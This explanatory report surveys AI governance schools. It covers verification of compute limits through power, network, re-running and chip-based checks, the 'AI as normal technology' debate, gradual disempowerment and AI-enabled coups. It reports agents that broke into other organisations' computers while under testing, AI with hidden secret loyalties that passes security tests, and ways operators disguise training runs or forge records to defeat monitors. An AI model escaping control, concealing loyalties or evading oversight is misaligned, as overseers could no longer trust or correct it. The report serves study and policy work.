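*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) introduces a method for finding that rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had declared as ordinary use of a model but had not otherwise tried to hide. It raised a false alarm 1% of the time, and the meter needed to take only two readings a second.

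They also tested eight ways of disguising a run. Against the most successful disguise, the method still caught at least 87% of runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also meant that training needed 93% to 267% more compute for the same result, so a cheap meter could force cheats to use more compute even when it failed to catch them. But these results come from simulated power data, and a real data centre has cooling systems, faults and a mixture of customers.

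Even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, inspectors who monitored 1,000 honest operators daily would wrongly suspect about one of them each day. Inspectors therefore have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first request an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand that the operator pause the chips.

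A more recent paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), uses the measured electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip to check its owner's claims about what the chip is doing. Measuring each chip should give more detail than measuring a whole building, but it requires far more sensors.

Network monitoring tracks the data that chips exchange with each other or with the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but anyone who later receives the data can confirm that it matches. The operator would then have to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. If any traffic were unexplained, inspectors would know that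 the chips had done undeclared work.

Hashes reveal very little, so the main threat to secrecy comes from the monitoring devices, which could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Both sides would need to agree on a simple, public design and take some of the devices apart to check them. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices that sit outside the chip in perhaps as little as several months, because these devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing. They add that nobody yet knows how difficult or costly monitoring network traffic on a large scale would be.

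### Re-running part of the work

Power and network records can show how much work a data centre did, but inspectors also need to know whether a declared training run really happened as described. Shavit's method works as follows:

1. At random moments, each chip saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of that copy.
2. The operator keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
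3. Inspectors choose some of the hashes and ask the operator for the training record that explains them.
4. A secure computer repeats short segments of the training. It starts from one intermediate version, uses the declared data and checks that the result is close to the next version.

The method relies on the fact that a model's billions of numbers depend on everything that happened during training, so it should be very hard to invent a false history that produces the same numbers. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, but repeating a small sample can be enough. If an operator divided a run into 10,000 segments and falsified 5% of them, inspectors who repeated 100 random segments would have a better than 99% chance of finding a false one.

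Chips do not produce exactly the same numbers each time, so inspectors have to accept small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit. Researchers have also found that an operator might be able to forge a training record, and are still developing tests to detect forgeries. Training records contain nearly everything a company wants to keep secret, so this method depends on secure computers more than any other method does.

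A commercial version may help to develop the technology by giving engineers experience with real systems. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets customers check whether an AI company has trained or used the model they paid for. The company records intermediate results, and the customer recomputes a few selected parts in a protected area of a processor. Commercial success would not prove that the method could support a treaty, because a state has more to gain from deceiving a rival than a company has from deceiving a customer.

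Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two groups that were building prototypes for governments in summer 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was combining network monitoring with partial re-running on a rack of H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing was testing verification methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team of attackers. That team decides what to test and publishes the results, including failures. This is more informative than a demonstration by the builders, who have an interest in showing that their products work. Both projects were still in progress, and Amodo's account contains no results.

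### Using the chips themselves

Some chips already have security features that could help verify an agreement. Secure boot prevents a chip from running unapproved basic software. Confidential computing lets several parties combine secret data in a program that they have all examined, and the chip then signs the result to show that it ran that program. With both features, a chip could issue a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. The UK AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing in a trial of private safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit group that develops privacy technology.

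Checks built into chips would give inspectors a more detailed view than any other method. Chips could also be designed to stop working without a current licence, so a hidden data centre would eventually become useless. But whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's AI industry, so several parties would have to approve any decision to withhold a licence.

Researchers disagree about how soon countries could rely on these features. Harack and colleagues think countries could start quickly, because some leading chips already support confidential computing. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined attack. They note that researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips several times, and that Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and a competitor's security technology in 2024. The disagreement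 is partly about who might attack, since a feature that can stop a company from deceiving its own government may fail against a superpower that has the chip in a laboratory.

Entirely new chip features would take several years to design and put into wide use. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, so fixing one could mean replacing the chips, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

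### Asking people, and spying on them

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence services need the least preparation, and only they could reveal an undeclared data centre that no registry has recorded. Baker and colleagues recommend private reporting channels limited to violations, so that employees could report cheating without publishing their company's secrets.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it is 87%. With 20 employees, it is 18%. Real employees influence each other, and a government could choose loyal people or threaten their families, so the true figures could be much lower.

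Intelligence services can follow the construction of large data centres and power stations without anyone's permission. Harack and colleagues think the services can learn the broad shape of a rival's AI programme this way, but cannot reliably tell what its computers are doing in detail. They would therefore use people and spies only to support technical methods of checking an agreement.

### What happens to a fixed limit

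Many proposed rules apply only to training runs above a certain amount of compute. Compute is a convenient measure because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. It becomes less useful as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

Suppose a rule covers every training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A cluster of 1,000 chips performs 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and reaches the threshold after 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. The table shows how long the same chips would need to train an equally capable model if training became three or six times as efficient each year.

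| Years from now | Three times a year | Six times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 days | 290 days |
| 1 | 96 days | 48 days |
| 2 | 32 days | 8 days |
| 3 | 11 days | 1.3 days |

A cheat could also use fewer chips instead of less time. After three years, 290 days of training would require 37 chips at the slower rate and five at the faster one. MIRI's draft treaty would let private owners keep 16 H100s without declaring them, which is more than the five needed at the faster rate. Faster chips would reduce the number needed further.

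The true rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of five to fourteen months. This is equivalent to improving about 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). Their data end in 2023, before AI systems did much of the programming at AI companies, so the rate may have risen since then. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is some evidence that it has, although the estimate is based on performance on tasks rather than training efficiency.

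So a fixed limit gradually stops covering the models it was meant to control. Governments could lower the limit each year, but inspections would become more burdensome. If the limit had to fall by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 10<sup>25</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP after three years. By Shavit's formula, the number of checks would then rise from about 76,000 a year to about two million, even if the number of chips in the world stayed the same.

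Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot indefinitely keep everyone from gaining a particular capability. They think it should be used to oversee the most advanced systems, so that society has time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could also limit chip production and perhaps large experiments with new algorithms, but that would be costly.

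This matters less for an agreement that covers only the largest projects at any given time. If the leading developers use ten times as much compute as before, governments can raise the limit and keep inspecting only those projects. It matters most for an agreement that has to prevent a specific dangerous ability, because the compute needed for that ability keeps falling.

### How much would each school need?

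A national lead requires the least verification at first. The leading country needs to know whether its rival is getting restricted chips, and location checks accurate to 20 miles can help with that. It would need much more verification if it later used its lead to negotiate an international safety regime, as Aschenbrenner proposes.

Deterrence requires a government to know when AI systems have taken over a rival's research. Measuring power use alone would not be enough, since it might show that training was happening but not how capable the model was. Closer monitoring could show when AI had taken over the research, but a government that lets its rival install monitors has already accepted a form of arms control.

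Verification is easiest among the members of a joint project, because they share the building and the staff. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable today. Checking countries outside the project is harder, though with a limit as high as 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, inspectors only need to look for very large training runs.

The pacing school needs to know how fast companies are improving their unreleased models. Embedded evaluators could observe this directly, and partial re-running could confirm that a company had not left a training run out of its records. For a slowdown that includes China, each government would need similar evidence about the other's companies. If an undetected violation gained the cheat only a few weeks, it would matter less than a violation of a halt.

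A halt needs almost complete monitoring for as long as it lasts, so even a 90% chance of catching each violation may not be enough. A high chance of detection might still deter governments from cheating. But it would not stop a government that believed its rival was already cheating, so a halt also needs a way for honest countries to prove quickly that they are complying.

### What remains to be built and tested

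Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They reached this view despite assuming that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could train large models across many small data centres. But they expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited, because armed forces are unlikely to let rivals examine them. The five-year estimate is an expert judgement and depends on governments paying for the work.

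The most urgent question is whether power and network monitors work in a real data centre whose operator is trying to defeat them. Tests on a few racks, like Lucid's, could produce useful answers within months. A test in a full-sized data centre would probably take a year or more, since a company would first have to agree to it. Testers should report false alarms as well as detections, because frequent false alarms would damage the trust that an agreement needs.

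Researchers also need to find out how small a difference they can allow between part of a training run and a repeat of it. Using several kinds of chip, one team could try to forge training records while another tried to detect the forgeries. A first contest might take a year, but the teams would have to repeat it whenever training methods changed.

It is harder to know whether American and Chinese experts could both trust the computers in a neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious work could produce such a centre. The two governments could begin with a small version containing only harmless models and let each side's experts try to extract the other's data. New security features inside AI chips would take longer, because chips with those features would need several years to become a large part of the world's supply.

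Finally, governments need a better estimate of how quickly training becomes more efficient. An independent laboratory could train models with each year's best published methods until they reached the same scores on a fixed set of tests, and record how much compute each one needed. The first comparison could be ready within a year, although a reliable trend would take several years. Companies keep some of their best methods secret, so without confidential results from them, the laboratory's estimate would be too low.

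## What if AI is a normal technology?

Members of the resilience school expect powerful AI to spread whatever governments do, and think its effects will come slowly enough for society to adapt. They would rather not depend on fixed limits on training compute, which become less effective as training becomes more efficient.

The main text of this school is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it will change society over decades, and that people can keep control of it as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

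### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress in AI into stages and argue that each has its own speed limits.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and experiments need expensive hardware |
| Turning methods into applications | A coding assistant | Products have to work reliably in the real world, where mistakes are costly |
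| Adopting the applications | A company that reorganises its work around AI | People, organisations and laws have to change |

The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put millions of unreliable cars on the road.

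Adoption can take even longer. Electricity did little for factories' productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. At first, owners just replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came only when they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Organisations are especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the warning was of little use.

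So a sudden advance in methods doesn't have to cause a sudden change in the economy. Narayanan gave an example from his own field in his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology). He said that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast.

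### Why ordinary institutions might keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI systems from acquiring great power than work out how to give a very powerful system the right goals, which is the usual focus of people who fear superintelligence. They argue that an AI's ability to change the world depends on what people let it do, and that people who use AI tools become more capable as the tools do.

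Many of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for controlling AI already exist. Auditors can test a system before anyone uses it, and monitors can watch it afterwards. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when something goes wrong. Under the security principle of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

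They also think organisations will insist on it for selfish reasons. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. But customers and regulators put too little pressure on social media companies, because it is much harder to trace social harm to an algorithm than a crash to a car.

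### Resilience instead of restriction

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with nonproliferation, or limiting how many people or countries can get powerful AI. Nonproliferation measures include export controls, licences to build large models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could keep limiting who may build powerful AI models for long, because the methods are widely known and keep getting cheaper to use. They also think such limits make society more fragile. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will depend on the same one, and a flaw in it will affect them all. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. And if a restricted model leaked, a society that had relied on keeping it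 secret would have few other defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that restricting AI to a few companies, overseen by a few officials, gives those companies and officials more control over everyone else. If AI is a normal technology, the greatest dangers come from people who use it to exploit workers, spread surveillance or weaken democracy. A policy that makes a superintelligence easier to contain can therefore make these dangers worse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that compromise won't remove this conflict.

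In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. It later relaxed these rules, and encryption made online banking possible. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some limits, such as chip export controls, and agree that a short delay can give defenders time to prepare. But they say a serious attempt at nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, and even paid access to the best closed ones.

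One can reject nonproliferation without expecting slow progress. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could help people kill thousands or millions if it keeps advancing rapidly. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that a serious nonproliferation regime would be ineffective and damage freedom.

Resilience also differs from a light-touch policy, in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to disclose more about their systems and report accidents. They want governments to protect whistleblowers, hire technical experts and pay for defences. They admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. A government could easily follow their advice to leave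 developers free, which requires no spending, and neglect the measures that are supposed to make this safe.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and software that can be proved free of certain flaws. Buterin wants defences that don't require anyone to decide who the good people are, because whoever makes that decision gains power over everyone else. He is less confident than Narayanan and Kapoor that such defences will be enough. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), he suggested that the world might also need a way to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time.

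### Software flaws and engineered viruses

Software security is the resilience school's strongest example. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, far faster than any person could. Criminals can download fuzzers too, but defenders can run them before releasing a product, know their own systems better, and can fix the flaws they find. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can help defenders in the same way.

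Security fixes only help once people install them. Suppose defenders get a powerful new model three months before attackers get one as good. A software company takes a month to find and fix a flaw, and a hospital takes another six months to install the update. The hospital is exposed for four months. If it could install updates in two months, it would not be exposed. Keeping the model from attackers for four more months would have the same effect, but governments would have to do it again for every new model.

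MIRI, which compares four scenarios including a light-touch one, objects that some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. Engineered viruses are the clearest example. An attacker needs to succeed only once, whereas defenders may have to develop a vaccine and give it to billions of people.

Narayanan and Kapoor would try to stop such an attack earlier. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers' requests, and governments could track dangerous materials. This is a good answer while AI supplies mainly information, but it would be weaker if AI could also teach the practical skills or help to disguise an order. Screening also fails if an attacker can find one supplier that doesn't do it. Since screening is itself a restriction, the school in effect prefers to restrict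 access to viruses instead of AI. That may well be wiser, but it has to work in every field where an attack could be catastrophic.

### What the school assumes

Resilience depends on having time to learn from mistakes. For example, regulators put new curbs on stock trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Learning from accidents is a sensible way to govern a technology if people can survive them, but it fails if the first serious accident leaves no chance to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero and that research might settle the question.

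The school also assumes that no country gains a decisive strategic advantage by reaching some level of AI first. In his keynote, Narayanan rejected the idea of a race to AGI because a country benefits from AI only as its people and companies learn to use it. RAND similarly divides national competition into five races, including those to adopt AI throughout the economy and to manage its risks. But the 2025 essay explicitly leaves out military AI, the area where supporters of a national lead and of deterrence expect a decisive advantage. A reader could therefore accept its account of AI in offices and hospitals and still worry about a rival country developing superintelligence.

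Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulation has ended many races between companies to cut corners, for example in food, mining and aviation. They see less reason for countries to race, because a country that uses unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself, as with nuclear power. That reasoning holds for a faulty medical AI, but an AI that spreads through the internet would not stay in the country that built it.

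This school's approach requires little verification, but it can't avoid irreversible choices. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to encourage open-weight models cautiously and to be ready to change course. But a government that changed course could prevent only later releases, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

### Slow firms and fast models

The evidence on adoption mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were using AI agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI increased programmers'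 coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, roughly as one would expect if writing code was never what mainly limited releases.

Some groups show signs of larger effects. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, although their paper's title includes the phrase "No Widespread Displacement".

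Unreliability may explain part of the delay. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time. A company can safely give it the tasks it always gets right, but if its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan reported that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

The models themselves have improved very quickly. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length was roughly three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. METR's tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like environments that people can solve, the best score on the ARC Prize Foundation's standard test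 rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

The normal view allows for methods to improve rapidly, so these results don't refute it. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google for not releasing the code or the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines. But they agreed that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

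The incidents of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the essay. It argues that AI's risks come mainly from using systems rather than developing them, and that a system has to prove itself before anyone gives it access to something important. The agents that broke into other organisations' computers did so while their developers were still testing them, and nobody had decided to give them that access. In the school's favour, the damage was limited, and the companies responded by pausing and by tightening their controls. But a similar escape by a more capable system might not leave time for corrections.

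Recent evidence also casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-argued champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had already dismissed charity experiments as weak tests, because people often donate willingly. Their prediction may still hold as worded, but there turned out to be more room to improve on human persuaders than the essay suggested.

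### The dispute with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in the same month as the essay, describes AI systems that take over AI research and quickly make themselves superintelligent. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their reply to the essay from the AI Futures Project, says that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals, when the boldest ones matter more. Individual doctors already use chatbots without waiting for their hospitals' approval. More importantly, AI companies can use their own newest models immediately, and few regulations stop them.

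They also see no reason for AI's limits to lie close to human ability. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns. They compare ordinary safeguards for controlling AI to a good password, which stops common criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. They think people will need assurance that very capable AI is loyal, just as an agency facing such an enemy also has to make sure its own staff are loyal.

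Despite this, the two groups published a joint statement in November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agree on several points that matter for policy:

- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal.
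- Alignment is unsolved, so nobody should rely on it as the only defence or let today's AI control critical systems.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures and allow independent audits, and governments need their own experts.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

They also agreed that AI might match expert scores on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028, so we can't use a high score on them to determine which group is right.

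The remaining dispute is mainly about what happens when AI automates AI research. If AI does a fraction *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast.

| Share of research done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

While people still do a substantial part of the work, they limit the overall speed, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the speed rises steeply as AI's share of the work nears 100%, even if that share grows smoothly, so *AI 2027* can describe progress as continuous and still predict an explosion. The calculation leaves out experiments, which need chips and time no matter how little people contribute.

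Evidence on how much AI research is automated is mixed. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* claimed that the leading American companies had begun to automate large parts of their research. In September, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic based the figures on ratings by its own models.

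Narayanan's team tested a more open-ended kind of research. It gave agents questions that researchers had already studied but not yet published findings on, and the original researchers judged the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both studies. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay on this work titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases are very few, and the word "yet" matters because agents that can already do the engineering may need only better judgement.

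Narayanan now says that his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think it would lead directly to superintelligence. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years, before it could cure a disease. This argument is persuasive about medicine and much of the economy, but less reassuring about dangers that can arise without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

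### Would the warning come in time?

It is hard to say what would prove the normal view wrong. In a 2025 guide to their essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their worldview as almost tautological. They also told readers who had adopted the view after a disappointing new model that they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model would not count against it.

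The clearest test both groups have accepted is strong AGI in widespread use within a decade, but by then it would be too late to prepare, so an earlier sign would be more useful. According to a comment on the online forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Researchers could also look for an early sign in agents' reliability by giving them the same everyday tasks each month and recording how often they succeed and how often they fail badly. The joint statement says that none of its authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, so dependable agents well before then would favour the *AI 2027* group.

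Measurements inside AI companies might give an earlier warning. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 448*, describes 14 metrics that researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford University proposed for tracking the automation of AI research. But the warning may be weak until late. If AI's share of research rose by ten percentage points every two months, research would be only twice as fast when the share reached 50%, but ten times as fast eight months later. People might also become worse at noticing the change, because a workshop described by Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, concluded that human oversight would probably decline as AI did more of the research.

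Both groups said in 2025 that they were working on metrics to distinguish their two futures. They could also agree beforehand on which results would change their advice. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor could name the share of research that would have to be automated before they stopped encouraging open-weight releases. The *AI 2027* group could name a date after which they would expect slower progress if research still depended on humans.

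Governments would also need to know how long each defence takes to build. Researchers could record how quickly hospitals install urgent software updates, or how long a country takes to get every DNA supplier to screen its orders. If a defence takes three years and the best warning sign gives eight months' notice, governments have to start building it before they know which group is right.

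## What if people lose influence gradually, or to other people?

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on companies, courts and voters to correct AI's mistakes as they appear. Members of the structural school fear that AI will weaken the pressures that make institutions serve people. They think this could happen even if every AI system worked as its owner intended, because competition rewards whoever hands more decisions to AI.

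### Harm without a culprit

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) begins with two familiar kinds of risk: accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses a system unethically, often to do harm. Because both focus on the last step before the harm, Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes everyone's incentives.

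Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways of 1914 as an example. European armies depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate how much this contributed to the First World War, but the trains worked properly and nobody misused them. They compare such a situation to an avalanche, and suggest it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

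Incentives can also help cause an apparent accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing their unit. The crash involved a bad decision as well as bad incentives, so "structural" is a better label for one cause of a harm than for a separate class of events.

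### Why institutions need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people influence economies, cultures and states partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on their labour and thought. That dependence creates an incentive to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. It is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

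In the United States, labour income is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of that income and their influence over what companies produce. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to faster and cheaper rivals. People might still be richer than they are now while controlling a shrinking part of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities because AI businesses had outbid them for land and energy.

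Culture has depended on people too. An idea that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep such an idea in circulation. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now easily imitate it. The harm was small, and people did much to spread the personality, so this is only weak evidence that AI could sustain a culture of its own.

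### A state that lives on AI revenue

The argument is clearest for governments, which need people in several ways.

| What a state needs | How this protects people | How AI could weaken the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and taxpayers | The state gains by educating people and keeping them productive | AI companies pay most of the taxes |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let a government fall | AI does the surveillance and fighting |
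| Officials and judges | They use their own judgement when they apply the law | AI drafts, interprets and enforces the law |

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year in taxes, including $80 billion from people's wages and spending. A strike that halved people's payments would cost it 40% of its revenue. AI companies then grow until the government's tax revenue reaches $1,000 billion, while people still pay $80 billion. The same strike would now cost it only 4%.

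Nobody has taken anything from the citizens at this point, and they may have better public services than before. But the government has less to lose by ignoring them. It could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would protect people from poverty. However, they would come to depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a "shifted burden", because the remedy for an economic problem puts more strain on politics.

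Their closest precedent is the rentier state, a government that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and so needs its citizens less. The precedent is suggestive, though Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. However, Norway already had strong democratic institutions, and most of its adults still work and pay tax, so it doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

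David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave a historical version of the argument in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. Without jobs, people would have more time to protest, and governments might restrict their freedom to avoid being overwhelmed. People who lived on shares of a fixed public fund would also have less reason to defend each other's rights, because a larger share for one group would mean less for another.

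Duvenaud compares humanity to kings who became figureheads. But Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France lost power in violent conflicts, so the comparison does little to support the idea that people could lose control without noticing.

### Seizing power with AI

People could also lose influence suddenly, to a few other people. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, begins from the fact that coup leaders have always needed supporters. Soldiers have to follow them and officials have to keep the country running, and any of these people can refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a very small group might seize power even in an established democracy. The report describes three routes:

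- A head of government or military commander replaces people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The leaders of an AI project give its systems a secret loyalty. The systems pass their security tests, and the armed forces adopt them before the loyalty shows.
- A few officials or executives keep the best AI for strategy, weapons design and hacking to themselves, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

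Davidson and his co-authors want developers to enforce rules against such uses, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These safeguards are more specific than most remedies for gradual disempowerment because they target people with identifiable plans. But auditors can't yet reliably find a well-hidden loyalty, and some of the rules would have to come from the leaders they are meant to restrain.

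Guarding against the two dangers also suggests different answers about whom a government's AI should obey. An AI that obeys the president makes a coup easier. If it serves the state as a whole, it is harder for any single person to misuse, but officials may end up approving whatever it recommends. It would probably be safer to divide the power to overrule and change the AI among ministers, legislators and courts.

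### Does competition leave people a choice?

Dafoe gives a general reason why people might hand over control unwillingly. The historian Alex Roland has argued that technology only opens a door, and that people decide whether to go through it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Japan, for example, limited its technological development for centuries, but hurried to industrialise after American steam-powered warships arrived in 1853.

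This process can work even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose companies run mostly by AI start with 10% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while the rest keep their own methods and grow by 5%. After twenty years, the AI-run companies would have about 62% of the market. If a law or tax removed their advantage, their share would stay at 10%. The outcome of competition therefore depends on the rules, which a government can change for companies inside its borders. No authority can do the same for rival states, so they would have to agree on rules themselves.

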